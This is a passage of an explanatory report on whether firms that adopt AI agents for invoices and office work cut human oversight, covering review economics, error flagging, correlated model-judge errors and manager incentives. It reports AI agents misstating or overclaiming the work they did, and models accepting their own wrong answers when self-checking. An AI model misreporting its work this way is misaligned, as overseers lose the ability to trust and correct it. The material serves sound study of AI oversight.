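# When firms adopt AI agents to cut labour costs, do they also cut human oversight?

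## What human oversight of an agent consists of, and what cutting it would mean

Human oversight of automation consists of people watching the software, checking what it produces, dealing with the cases it cannot handle, and holding the power to stop it or reverse what it did. Firms have long automated office work to save wages, and they have recently begun handing some of it to AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions in other systems. Oversight costs wages too, so a firm that adopts an agent to spend less on wages has a reason to spend less on the people who watch it. It is hard to establish whether firms act on that reason, because no known study has followed motives and oversight spending in the same firms over time, and because people use "cutting oversight" to mean quite different things.

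### Paying a supplier's invoice

Suppose a firm pays its suppliers by invoice. Before automation, a clerk opens the email, identifies the supplier, types the amounts into the accounting system, picks a ledger account, and compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. A manager approves it and the firm pays. Much of this checking has no separate line in the budget, because the clerk who types in the amount is also the person who notices that it is ten times last month's.

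Microsoft sells an agent that takes over much of this. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the software monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches each invoice to a known supplier, suggests a ledger account for each line and writes a draft. It does not post the invoice to the accounts. A person must approve the draft, and must also approve any new supplier record. The typing has gone, but a good deal of human work remains:

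- An administrator sets the agent's permissions: which records it can read and change, and which employees can give it tasks.
- Someone does the monitoring, which means watching whether the automation is running and behaving as expected. Microsoft's system shows a count of tasks that need attention and a timeline of the agent's steps.
- Someone does the review, which means checking individual outputs before or after they take effect. Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities* describes a field-by-field procedure, with an orange icon beside values in which the software has low confidence.
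- People handle exceptions, the cases the automation rejects, flags or gets wrong. Missing data and unknown suppliers are typical.
- People repair what went wrong. An employee who stops one of these tasks cannot restart it and may have to finish the document by hand. A payment to the wrong account takes longer to put right.
- Someone answers the supplier who complains. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of agent failures, has a category for cases where the people affected cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or get a remedy.

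The customer decides how thorough most of this oversight is. Users can skip an automatic email-verification step to save time. Microsoft describes a mailbox arrangement in which employees check invoices for possible fraud first, but it is optional. Even the mandatory approval only guarantees that somebody presses a button, and the employer decides how much time that person gets to read beforehand.

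### Robots that stop and agents that carry on

How much oversight a process needs depends partly on the software. Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that follows fixed rules to do clerical work through the same screens a person would use. RPA appeals to firms because they can keep the programs they already have, according to *ProAgent* (2023), an early design for adding language models to RPA. But the script can fail when a button moves or a form field is renamed, and *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling agents' errors, lists constant human oversight and maintenance among the drawbacks. Still, such failures are usually visible. Olivera's *Invoice Processing Maturity* (2026) describes the traditional pattern for invoices, in which the workflow pauses when a rule fails and a person resolves the case.

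An AI agent has fewer such stops. One reason to buy an agent is that it can handle an invoice in a layout nobody anticipated, but it can also produce a wrong answer that looks right and carry on. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) points out that the checks firms built for scripts do not catch these errors. The checks can confirm that a step took place and that its output has the correct format, but not that the content is true.

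*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' errors to their causes, gives the example of an agent handling a $45,000 invoice. The agent followed a procedure that treated anything under $50,000 as standard, although company policy had since changed to require a procurement review above $25,000. The supplier's record was flagged for procurement review, and the purchase order showed procurement approval as pending. The agent noted that the supplier was approved and low-risk, and concluded "Good to proceed." A rule-based robot with the same outdated threshold would also have passed the invoice, but without a paragraph of reasoning that a hurried reviewer might accept.

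The two technologies differ in degree. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) built a robot and an agent to fetch breast-imaging reports from the same laboratory website, and ran both twice, a week apart, on the same patients. Out of 456 decisions about whether to download a document, the robot got 5 wrong and the agent 16. The agent missed five reports in the first run and none in the second. The robot's errors also went uncaught; it had sometimes captured the wrong part of the page. The test favoured the robot, because the agent ran on a small, older model and the website's layout never changed.

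Stronger models make fewer slips, but they still make plausible errors. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested nine leading mid-2026 models on 160 bookkeeping tasks. The best three usually found the right documents and then misapplied them. Claude Fable 5, for instance, mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. The designers had picked tasks that earlier models did badly on, so that figure does not show how well models handle routine invoices.

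Checking only the result will miss some of these errors. In *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated industries, agents reached the right outcome in 94% of banking cases, but they both reached it and followed the required process in only 6% of cases. *AgenTest* (2026) gives an example in which an agent changes a reservation on request and leaves a valid record, but the person asking is not the reservation's owner. In accounting, the error may be in the supporting evidence. Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *FinBalance* that one model cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it got the account and amount right.

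A reviewer also cannot safely rely on the agent's own account of its work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 user reports as cases where an agent misstated what it had done. In the tests for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Most of those runs ended in a report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention that the review was incomplete.

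Reading an agent's output takes paid time, but it appears to catch failures that automated tests miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system with 4,286 automated tests. In one incident, a stored error page reached the language model, which turned it into a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, some of them after weeks. Wu studied a single system and selected incidents for being silent, so the work gives no error rate.

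### Where the checking goes

An agent is useful because nobody has to watch every step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people watch less, the work of checking moves elsewhere rather than disappearing. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox, meaning that the less people watch, the more depends on the arrangements that replace their watching. Before the agent runs, someone must decide what it may do and which actions need confirmation. While it runs, the system must keep enough evidence for people to notice trouble and step in. Afterwards, someone must validate the result and repair any damage. If a dispute follows, the organisation needs to have kept the evidence and to offer a way to challenge the decision.

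Shi and DiFranzo follow a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace (the record of what happened), checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. The timing of a check matters as much as its existence, because an approval screen that appears after the bank transfer can't stop an invoice from being paid. Validation can also be ineffective, since a second check by the same model on the same data may miss the same errors the agent missed.

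They then looked for these functions in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. The tools agents could use were clear in 40 documents, and traces or monitoring in 37. Checkpoint placement was clear in 6, an independent validator in 4, recovery in 2 and a way to contest an agent's action in 1. One person did the primary coding, and the audit would miss any control that a firm never publishes, so it is weak evidence of what firms do, though decent evidence of what developers choose to describe.

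When measuring a cut, the argument about moving work matters more than the counts. An accounts department may lose three clerks while the IT department gains an administrator and internal audit gains a reviewer. Other work may leave the firm, as when a supplier's staff have to prove that they were not paid. The number of exceptions can also grow. Scheer (2026), in *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?*, a presentation for the finance training organisation IOFM, puts the share of invoices with exceptions at 8% without automation and 12–18% with it, partly because software detects mismatches that clerks overlooked. Scheer describes the figures as directional, and they are rough, since another slide rates anything much above 5% as fair or poor for an automated department. Scheer also warns that existing staff may absorb the extra exceptions without anyone measuring the cost.

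Software developers also spread their oversight work over time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers put effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan beforehand, rarely watched the agent live, and reviewed its output afterwards. How closely they reviewed it depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Light review of a throwaway prototype does not seem to be a failure of oversight.

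### Three meanings of a cut

A claim that a firm cut oversight can mean that total hours of oversight fell, that hours per decision fell, or that oversight now gets fewer hours than the errors justify. Only the last is underinvestment, which means spending less on oversight than the total losses it would prevent, including losses outside the firm.

Suppose a firm spends 50 hours a month checking 1,000 invoices, at three minutes each, and an hour of checking costs $40. Ten more hours would cost $400, so they are worth adding if they would prevent more than $400 of losses.

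| Situation | Invoices a month | Checking per invoice | Total checking | Losses 10 more hours would prevent | Too little checking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the agent | 1,000 | 3 min | 50 hours | $300 | No |
| No agent, fewer invoices | 600 | 3 min | 30 hours | $200 | No |
| Agent, more invoices | 2,400 | 2 min | 80 hours | $300 | No |
| Agent, cheap errors | 1,000 | 1.2 min | 20 hours | $250 | No |
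| Agent, costly errors | 1,000 | 1.2 min | 20 hours | $1,000 | Yes |
| Agent, costly errors that are hard to spot | 1,000 | 3.6 min | 60 hours | $900 | Yes |

With fewer invoices, total checking hours fall by 40% and the time per invoice stays the same. With 2,400 invoices, total hours rise but each invoice gets a third less time. When the agent's errors are cheap, total hours and time per invoice both fall by 60%, but the firm has no good reason to add hours unless errors become costly, in which case the same 20 hours are too few. In the bottom row, the firm checks more than it did before adopting the agent, but still not enough.

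So time sheets alone cannot show that a firm spends too little on checking. That also depends on what errors are getting through, which is harder for a firm to find out once it has reduced its checking. A firm's willingness to pay for checking also depends on how much of the loss it bears. If only $300 of the $1,000 falls on the firm and the rest on suppliers who are paid late, a firm that minimises its own costs would not pay for the extra hours.

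Hours spent on oversight are an imperfect measure of it because attention varies. People tend to check automation less when it usually works, especially if they have other tasks, which is called automation complacency. They may also follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, which is called automation bias.

### The labour-cost motive

Firms usually count the savings from automation in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, cutting checking from 50 hours a month to 20 saves a little under a fifth of an FTE. The saving is the same whether the agent's errors are minor or serious, so the motive for adopting might matter. A firm has a labour-cost motive when it adopts automation mainly to reduce spending on wages rather than to improve quality, speed or sales.

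It is hard to tell whether a firm adopted an agent mainly to cut labour costs. Microsoft promotes its invoice agent as a way to reduce manual data entry, speed up processing and keep full control of the accounts, and a buyer could want all three. A chief executive may tell employees that the agent will free them for better work and tell investors that it will lower costs, and believe both. Within one firm, a finance director who approved the purchase to save on wages and an accounts manager who wanted fewer late payments would answer a survey differently. Motives can also change after adoption, as when a project that began as a way to pay suppliers faster becomes a way to cut staff in the next tight budget. These cautions are based on how organisations ordinarily work, and nobody appears to have measured how far stated and real motives differ in this setting.

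Documents from the time of the decision are probably a better guide to a firm's motive than later statements. A business case that counts FTEs and sets aside nothing for review is fairly strong evidence of a labour-cost motive, particularly if the budget removed the posts before the agent had handled any invoices. Job cuts alone are weaker evidence, because a firm that cared only about accuracy might also cut typing jobs it no longer needed.

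## How much checking a cost-minimising firm would pay for

A business case that includes no money for review may be correct, because some errors cost less to tolerate than to find. We can see when this is true by working out how much checking a firm would pay for if it cared only about its own costs.

### The calculation for one case

Call each invoice, claim or order that the agent handles a case. Seven quantities matter:

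- w, the wages the firm saves because no clerk does the case
- a, the cost of running the agent on it
- r, the cost of having a person review it
- p, the chance that the agent gets it wrong
- d, the chance that a review catches an error that is there
- L, what an uncaught error costs the firm
- s, the share of cases that people review

The firm gains w and pays a on every case. Reviews add an average of s × r. If reviewers pick cases at random, they catch a fraction s × d of the errors, and the rest cost L each. So:

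Net saving per case = w − a − s·r − p(1 − s·d)L

Reviewing one more case costs r and has a p·d chance of preventing a loss of L, so the review pays for itself when p·d·L is greater than r.

Suppose a clerk costs $5 a case, the agent costs $0.50 and a review costs $1.50. The agent gets 2% of cases wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $50. With no review, errors cost an average of $1 a case and the firm saves $3.50. With full review, errors cost only $0.20 a case, but the reviews cost $1.50 and the saving falls to $2.80. The firm therefore saves more without review, unless the error rate rises above 3.75% or the cost of an uncaught error rises above about $94.

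Neither w nor a affects whether a review pays, though both affect whether an agent is worth using at all. A firm that saves $50 in wages on each case has the same reason to check as one that saves $5. The formula leaves out the clerk's own mistakes, which understates the case for the agent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, deals with this by counting only the errors that get through beyond those in unaided work. In one of its examples, a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to sort out later.

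Factories have used a similar rule for decades. Baudin (2017) describes the version that W. Edwards Deming, the American quality-control expert, published in 1986. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. It inspects nothing if the share of defective parts is below the result, and everything if the share is above it. In the example, the result is 3% rather than 3.75% because Deming's rule assumes inspectors catch every error. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, the rule also assumes, among other things, that the factory tests the finished product and that any product with a defective part fails. The factory therefore finds the defects it accepted. An accounts department that pays the wrong supplier may have no such final test, which makes L harder to estimate.

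*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same rule for data that software reads from financial documents. Under this rule, no single confidence threshold suits every field on a form. A wrong bank account number costs more than a misspelt description, so account numbers are worth reviewing at a much lower chance of error. The paper also warns that reviewers differ in skill, create queues and make errors of their own, which the formula leaves out.

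### What a review costs, and how long it should last

In the example, a review costs 30% of what the clerk cost. The best available figure for professional work is close to that, though rough. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested AI models from OpenAI and other companies on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own jobs. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, or 27% as long. Lijo points out that this review time limits the gain from any model, however fast. If an expert reviews every output, the work can go at most about 3.7 times faster. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, *GDPval* estimated a speed-up of only 1.12 to 1.39 times, because experts also had to redo failed attempts. The 109 minutes come from people grading outputs for the study, who may have read more or less carefully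 than they would at work.

Surveys of office workers also suggest that review takes a good deal of time:

- Glean, which sells AI software for the workplace, reports that workers spend an average of 6.4 hours a week supplying AI tools with context, checking their output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. The workers put their savings from automation at roughly 11 hours a week.
- Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* puts rework at 37% of the time that AI saves. According to Quartz, Workday, another software company, surveyed 3,200 employees in North America, Europe and Asia.
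- Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, reports that small and mid-sized businesses spend 26% of their time with AI on reworking its output. The businesses that spent longest on this were more likely to report large productivity gains, perhaps because checking pays or perhaps because heavy users do more of everything.

These are workers' own estimates, they cover AI tools in general rather than agents, and they don't separate checking from repair. So none of them gives a usable value for r, but they make it unlikely that r is close to zero.

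A firm also has to decide how long each review should last. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error when there is one. Each extra minute is less likely to find an error than the one before, so beyond some point further checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to sort out if the reviewer misses it. Checking then saves time on average only if the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. Expected total time is lowest with about 4 minutes of checking at an error rate of 2%, and about 12 minutes at 10%.

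At either error rate, 0.85% of the work goes out with an error in it. In this calculation, a better AI speeds up the work without reducing that share, until the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact result depends on the assumed pattern of search, and Lijo found that the share of missed errors changes under other patterns. Even so, a firm that shortens its reviews after switching to a better AI may be making the cost-minimising choice under this calculation.

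### Reviewing the cases most likely to be wrong

If the firm can tell which cases are risky, reviewing those cases can be worth the cost. Suppose the agent flags 10% of cases, and those cases contain 70% of the errors. The error rate among flagged cases is then 14%, so a $1.50 review prevents an average of $5.60 in losses. Among the other cases the error rate is about 0.67%, and a review prevents an average of only $0.27 in losses. If people review only the flagged cases, reviews cost $0.15 per case overall and uncaught errors cost $0.44. The firm saves about $3.91 per case, more than with no review or full review.

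The best policy depends on what an error costs:

| Review policy | Net saving if an error costs $10 | If it costs $50 | If it costs $500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $4.30 | $3.50 | −$5.50 |
| A random 10% | $4.17 | $3.43 | −$4.85 |
| The flagged 10% | $4.26 | $3.91 | −$0.05 |
| Everything | $2.96 | $2.80 | $1.00 |

With these numbers, a cost-minimising firm reviews nothing if an error costs less than about $13, the flagged cases if it costs between $13 and $281, and everything if it costs more.

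This depends on how good the flags are, and published results vary. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested ways of ranking AI translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The 20% of the text ranked riskiest held an estimated 40% of the major errors. Flags of that quality would raise the saving in the example from $3.50 to $3.52, hardly enough to justify setting them up.

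An AI model's own confidence rating is the cheapest way to choose which decisions a person should check, but it is often a poor one. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a model that classified changes in patients' drug treatment. To bring the remaining errors down to 5%, clinicians would have had to review 81.9% of patients if they picked at random, 62.2% if they started with the model's least confident decisions, and 44.6% if they used a purpose-built selection method. The model had rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 96% of its decisions, so the ratings gave little basis for ranking them.

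Still, a weak signal can be worth having. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran six kinds of document work from financial services through four AI models, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output. Without a confidence score, a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to check all of the output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the reviewer had to check only 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half, as a firm would have to do. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a firm would probably have to review more than 49%. For summaries of long documents, stated confidence was almost no guide to which claims were right.

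Firms might flag errors more accurately by using the model's internal activity. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, trained a small classifier on the internal activity of three open models as they judged their own answers to maths problems. With only 5% of answers going to review, the classifier found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the models' own verdicts did. It worked less well on a set of problems it had not been trained on, and a firm that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see its internal activity. Gulati and Wunder also show that the standard score for ranking methods is an average over every possible share of cases reviewed, from none to all. For a firm that can pay to review only 5% of cases, the share of errors a method finds at that level is a more useful measure.

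The cases most likely to be wrong are not always the best ones to review, because d and L also vary from case to case. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking cases by the risk of error multiplied by how fixable the error is and how much harm it would do, divided by the cost of the review. The researchers compared this with ranking by risk alone on 720 test answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review a fifth. The two rankings selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but about 102 of those chosen by the combined ranking could be corrected from the available evidence, against about 43 of those chosen by risk alone. The researchers assigned the fixability scores themselves, so a firm would need to work out its own from experience.

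Software that flags cases for review misses some errors, and ordinary review of the unflagged cases can catch some of them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of US food-benefit payments. When the simulated software flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when the other cases also received ordinary review.

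### Where the motive comes in

The formula has no term for the firm's motive, so two firms with the same seven numbers should buy the same reviews, even if one adopted the agent to cut wages and the other to serve customers better. The cost-cutting firm in the example would pay people to review the flagged cases, because that costs $0.41 less per case than not reviewing them.

Lijo ran an experiment with something close to a pure cost minimiser, an AI reviewer checking short briefs that each contained nine figures from company accounts. Its instructions set the time for looking up a figure at 3 minutes and the loss from letting an error through at 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. When Lijo truthfully gave the error rate as 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and at 10% or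 more it checked everything in every review. Lijo then gave the rate as 3% when it was really 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to 135 minutes of later losses.

Both conditions used the same instruction to minimise costs, so the damage came entirely from a wrong value of p. The experiment tested one AI model that was told its costs explicitly, so it is not direct evidence about managers. It does illustrate how a firm could try to minimise its costs and still check far too little.

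A firm's motive for adopting an agent can affect how much it checks the agent's work by shaping which costs it counts. Wages and review time appear in the budget every month, but losses from errors tend to show up later and elsewhere, as disputed payments or lost customers. If the firm in the example leaves error losses out of its accounts, it will record a saving of $4.50 a case with no review and $4.35 with review of the flagged cases. It would then drop the reviews and report a gain of $0.15 a case, when it had actually lost $0.41 a case. A firm that bought the agent to save wages seems more likely to keep its accounts this way, because it set out to measure wages. This is an inference that no known study has tested.

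A firm's motive can also affect how much it values quality. The $50 might cover bank charges and an hour of someone's time. A firm that competes on reliability might add the business it expects to lose and arrive at $300. It should then review everything, while a rival with the same agent that uses the $50 figure reviews a tenth. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but neither figure has to include losses that fall on outsiders.

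*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that deploying unverified systems will become "privately rational" because the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying it, which takes human time and experience, is not. A cheaper agent does not by itself weaken the case for a review, since a does not affect that decision. The argument holds only if r rises and firms escape part of the loss. r could plausibly rise if agents take on longer tasks that are harder to check, or if many more cases compete for the same few experts. The paper offers a theoretical model and does not measure what firms spend on checking.

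### What random checks are for

A firm needs an estimate of p, the agent's error rate, to do this arithmetic, and it usually gets one by checking a random sample. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a random sample of 150 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.98^150). If reviewers notice only 80% of errors, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 91%.

If the firm handles 10,000 cases a month and about 200 of them contain errors, a random sample of 150 will include about three of those 200. Checking the sample costs $225 and prevents about $120 of losses, so as a way of removing errors it costs more than it saves. Deming objected to sampling in factories on similar grounds. According to Baudin, he thought it wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would get defective products.

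The sample is worth paying for because it helps the firm estimate its error rate. If the true rate were 6% instead of 2%, reviewing nothing would cost this firm $9,000 a month more than reviewing everything. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate. A firm that finds three errors in 150 cases can be fairly confident only that the true rate is between about 0.5% and 5%, a range that includes the break-even rate of 3.75%.

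Showing that an agent needs no review takes more checks than people might expect. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given level, a firm must check a certain number of cases and find no errors. Lijo's rule of thumb is that this number is about three divided by the level. The exact number is 352 for a break-even rate of 0.85% and 79 for the 3.75% in the example. The agent in the example has a 2% error rate, which is below 3.75%, but it has only about a one in five chance of getting 79 cases right in a row. The firm would probably need a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

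The sample also has to include cases that the agent did not flag, because otherwise the firm can't learn how many errors the flags miss. The firm has to repeat the sampling too, since Gulati and Wunder warn that a score used to find errors needs fresh validation whenever the model, the data or the way of running the model changes.

### Checks done by software

Software can make r much smaller. Suppose an automatic check costs $0.05 a case and catches 40% of errors. Running it on every case in the example raises the saving from $3.50 to $3.85, if false alarms cost nothing. Adding a second check that catches 40% of the errors the first one missed raises the saving to $4.04. But if the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, the saving falls from $3.85 to $3.80, because the firm pays for a check that catches nothing new. So for an extra check, the relevant d is its chance of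 catching the errors that remain.

Some automatic checks work so differently from the agent that they are unlikely to repeat its mistakes. For example, if an agent misreads a supplier's letter, a program that adds up the lines of an invoice and compares the total with the purchase order will not make the same error, because it does not use the letter. Such checks are cheap and dependable, but they cover only what somebody has written a rule for. For everything else, developers increasingly use a second language model to judge the agent's work, which is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

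Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, the marker gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

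Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to say which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. At that level of accuracy, when one model is wrong, a second would also be wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were unrelated. The researchers estimate that the three models together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

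Hossain and colleagues got much more independent evidence when they combined leading models with small open ones, but the larger group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models. A firm would therefore not necessarily do better by choosing the most unusual checker it can find.

How much models' errors overlap also seems to depend on the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models check agents' research and coding work against lists of requirements. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% for research and 21% for coding. One model tended to be too strict about coding work and the other two too lenient, so they made different errors. A firm's checker would be doing something closer to this than to answering multiple-choice questions, which is some reason for optimism about using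 a different model to check an agent's work.

Having a model check its own work appears to be less effective than using a different model. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models that read medical images to check their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer of its own than one from another model, even though it was not told whose answer it was. Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer helped little, because it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Larger models may do better, but Ahuja also had tools recheck their own work against the source document and found no gain in accuracy. The share of output that people had to review fell from 49% to 44%, but the work took nearly twice as long, and the remaining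 errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 set-ups, down from 17.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared having a model review its own work twice with having a second model do one of the reviews, using 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by the original model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the outside model did about as well as one from each, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. A cheap outside model did no better than the original.

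*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows mathematically that there is a limit to what adding more checkers of the same kind can achieve. Suppose a checker cannot detect 30% of the agent's errors and catches half of the others on each pass. One pass finds 35% of all the errors, two find 52.5%, three find about 61%, and no number of passes will find more than 70%. The paper also warns that a firm should test its checker on errors the agent really made, because a checker may do very well on planted errors and still miss the ones the agent tends to make.

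A check prevents a loss only if someone or something acts on what it finds. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but the response never removed the error. The sample included only failed runs, so it leaves out any that a check rescued. In a firm's estimate of d, however, a flagged error that goes uncorrected still counts as missed.

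## Why a savings target can push checking below that level

A firm that follows this arithmetic can still check too little, because it counts only its own losses. It may also check less than its own interest requires, because the managers who decide how much to check may gain nothing from getting it right. Economists have studied both problems in detail, mostly outside AI, in areas such as building work, prisons and factory safety.

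### When other people bear the loss

In the earlier example, a review costs $1.50, the agent gets 2% of cases wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. Suppose each uncaught error does $150 of damage, of which the firm bears $50. The other $100 falls on outsiders, such as a supplier who has to borrow because a payment arrived late.

| Review policy | Net saving per case, counting the firm's $50 | Counting the full $150 |
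| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $3.50 | $1.50 |
| The flagged 10% | $3.91 | $3.03 |
| Everything | $2.80 | $2.40 |

If the firm cannot flag risky cases, it must review every case or none. It skips review and keeps an extra $0.70 a case, while outsiders lose an extra $1.60. Counting all losses, full review yields $2.40 a case and no review yields $1.50. The firm would choose full review only if it bore at least $94 of the $150 loss, or about 63%.

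Good flags remove the conflict in this example because reviewing the flagged cases is the best policy both for the firm and overall. But the conflict returns if each error does $500 of total damage. Reviewing everything is then best overall, while a firm that still bears only $50 per error would review a tenth of cases. So losses that fall on others lead to too little checking only when they are large enough to change which policy is best overall.

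Outsiders can sometimes pass the loss back to the firm. A supplier who expects late payments can raise its prices, and workers in dangerous jobs can ask for higher pay. They can do this only if they know about the risk and are able to bargain over it. Firms seem to respond when more of the loss reaches them. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that injuries fell substantially after US states stopped employers from firing workers for claiming compensation.

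Losses that fall outside the firm may lead firms in general to check too little. But the calculation is the same whatever a firm's motive for buying the agent, so these losses don't explain why cost-cutting firms would check less than others.

### Managers rewarded for the wages they save

A savings target matters more directly when it affects managers' pay. In the standard analysis, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker has limited attention, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the others.

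Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest case is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. They assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how to divide it, so is willing to divide it as the owner prefers. Any bonus for speed makes speed pay better than care, so the builder spends all the time on speed. The owner therefore does best to offer no bonus.

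That all-or-nothing result depends on attention being perfectly interchangeable between the two tasks. In a more general version, and for a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best reward for a unit of measured work is:

Reward = value of the measured work − (unmeasured work it displaces × value of that unmeasured work)

Suppose an hour that an accounts manager spends finding wage savings is worth $100 to the firm, but takes half an hour away from improving the checks, which is worth $160 an hour. The firm loses $80 worth of that work, so the right reward for the hour spent on savings is $100 − $80 = $20. A bonus that pays the manager the full $100 is five times the right amount.

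The firm can lose far more than the manager gains. The earlier firm leaves error losses out of its accounts, so it records a gain when it drops the review of flagged cases. If it handles 10,000 cases a month and pays the manager 10% of recorded savings, dropping the review earns the manager an extra $150 a month, while the firm's true savings fall by $4,100. The firm then checks less than its own interest requires, even if outsiders lose nothing.

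But Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that fixed wages are so common because sensible employers anticipate this problem. An employer can weaken the bonus, or split the job so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. If a firm set a savings target for the accounts manager but paid a salaried reviewer from a separate budget that the manager couldn't cut, the target would do little harm. So the theory gives a reason to expect too little checking mainly where the person with the target also controls the checks.

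Some evidence suggests that companies do not always protect themselves in this way. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied injuries in US firms that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts, a sign that managers may have strained to reach a target. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), puts the injury rate in these firms about 12% above that in other firms. Among these firms, injuries were higher at those that had cut discretionary spending, which would include training and oversight. Injuries were also higher where employees produced more, so some of the difference may come from people working faster or longer. The gap was smaller in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation.

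Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found a related pattern in US coal mines. Safety worsened under stock-market ownership, mainly at the mines with the largest productivity gains. This trade-off between productivity and safety was concentrated where shareholders probably found it hardest to see what managers were doing. Both papers concern physical injuries and neither measured spending on oversight directly, but they are the closest evidence here on how a financial target affects work whose benefits are hard to see.

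### Quality that a contract cannot specify

Many firms pay another company to process their invoices or answer their customers, and that company may be the one using the agent. The contract can set a price per invoice and a deadline, but it can't easily specify how carefully someone must check a doubtful invoice.

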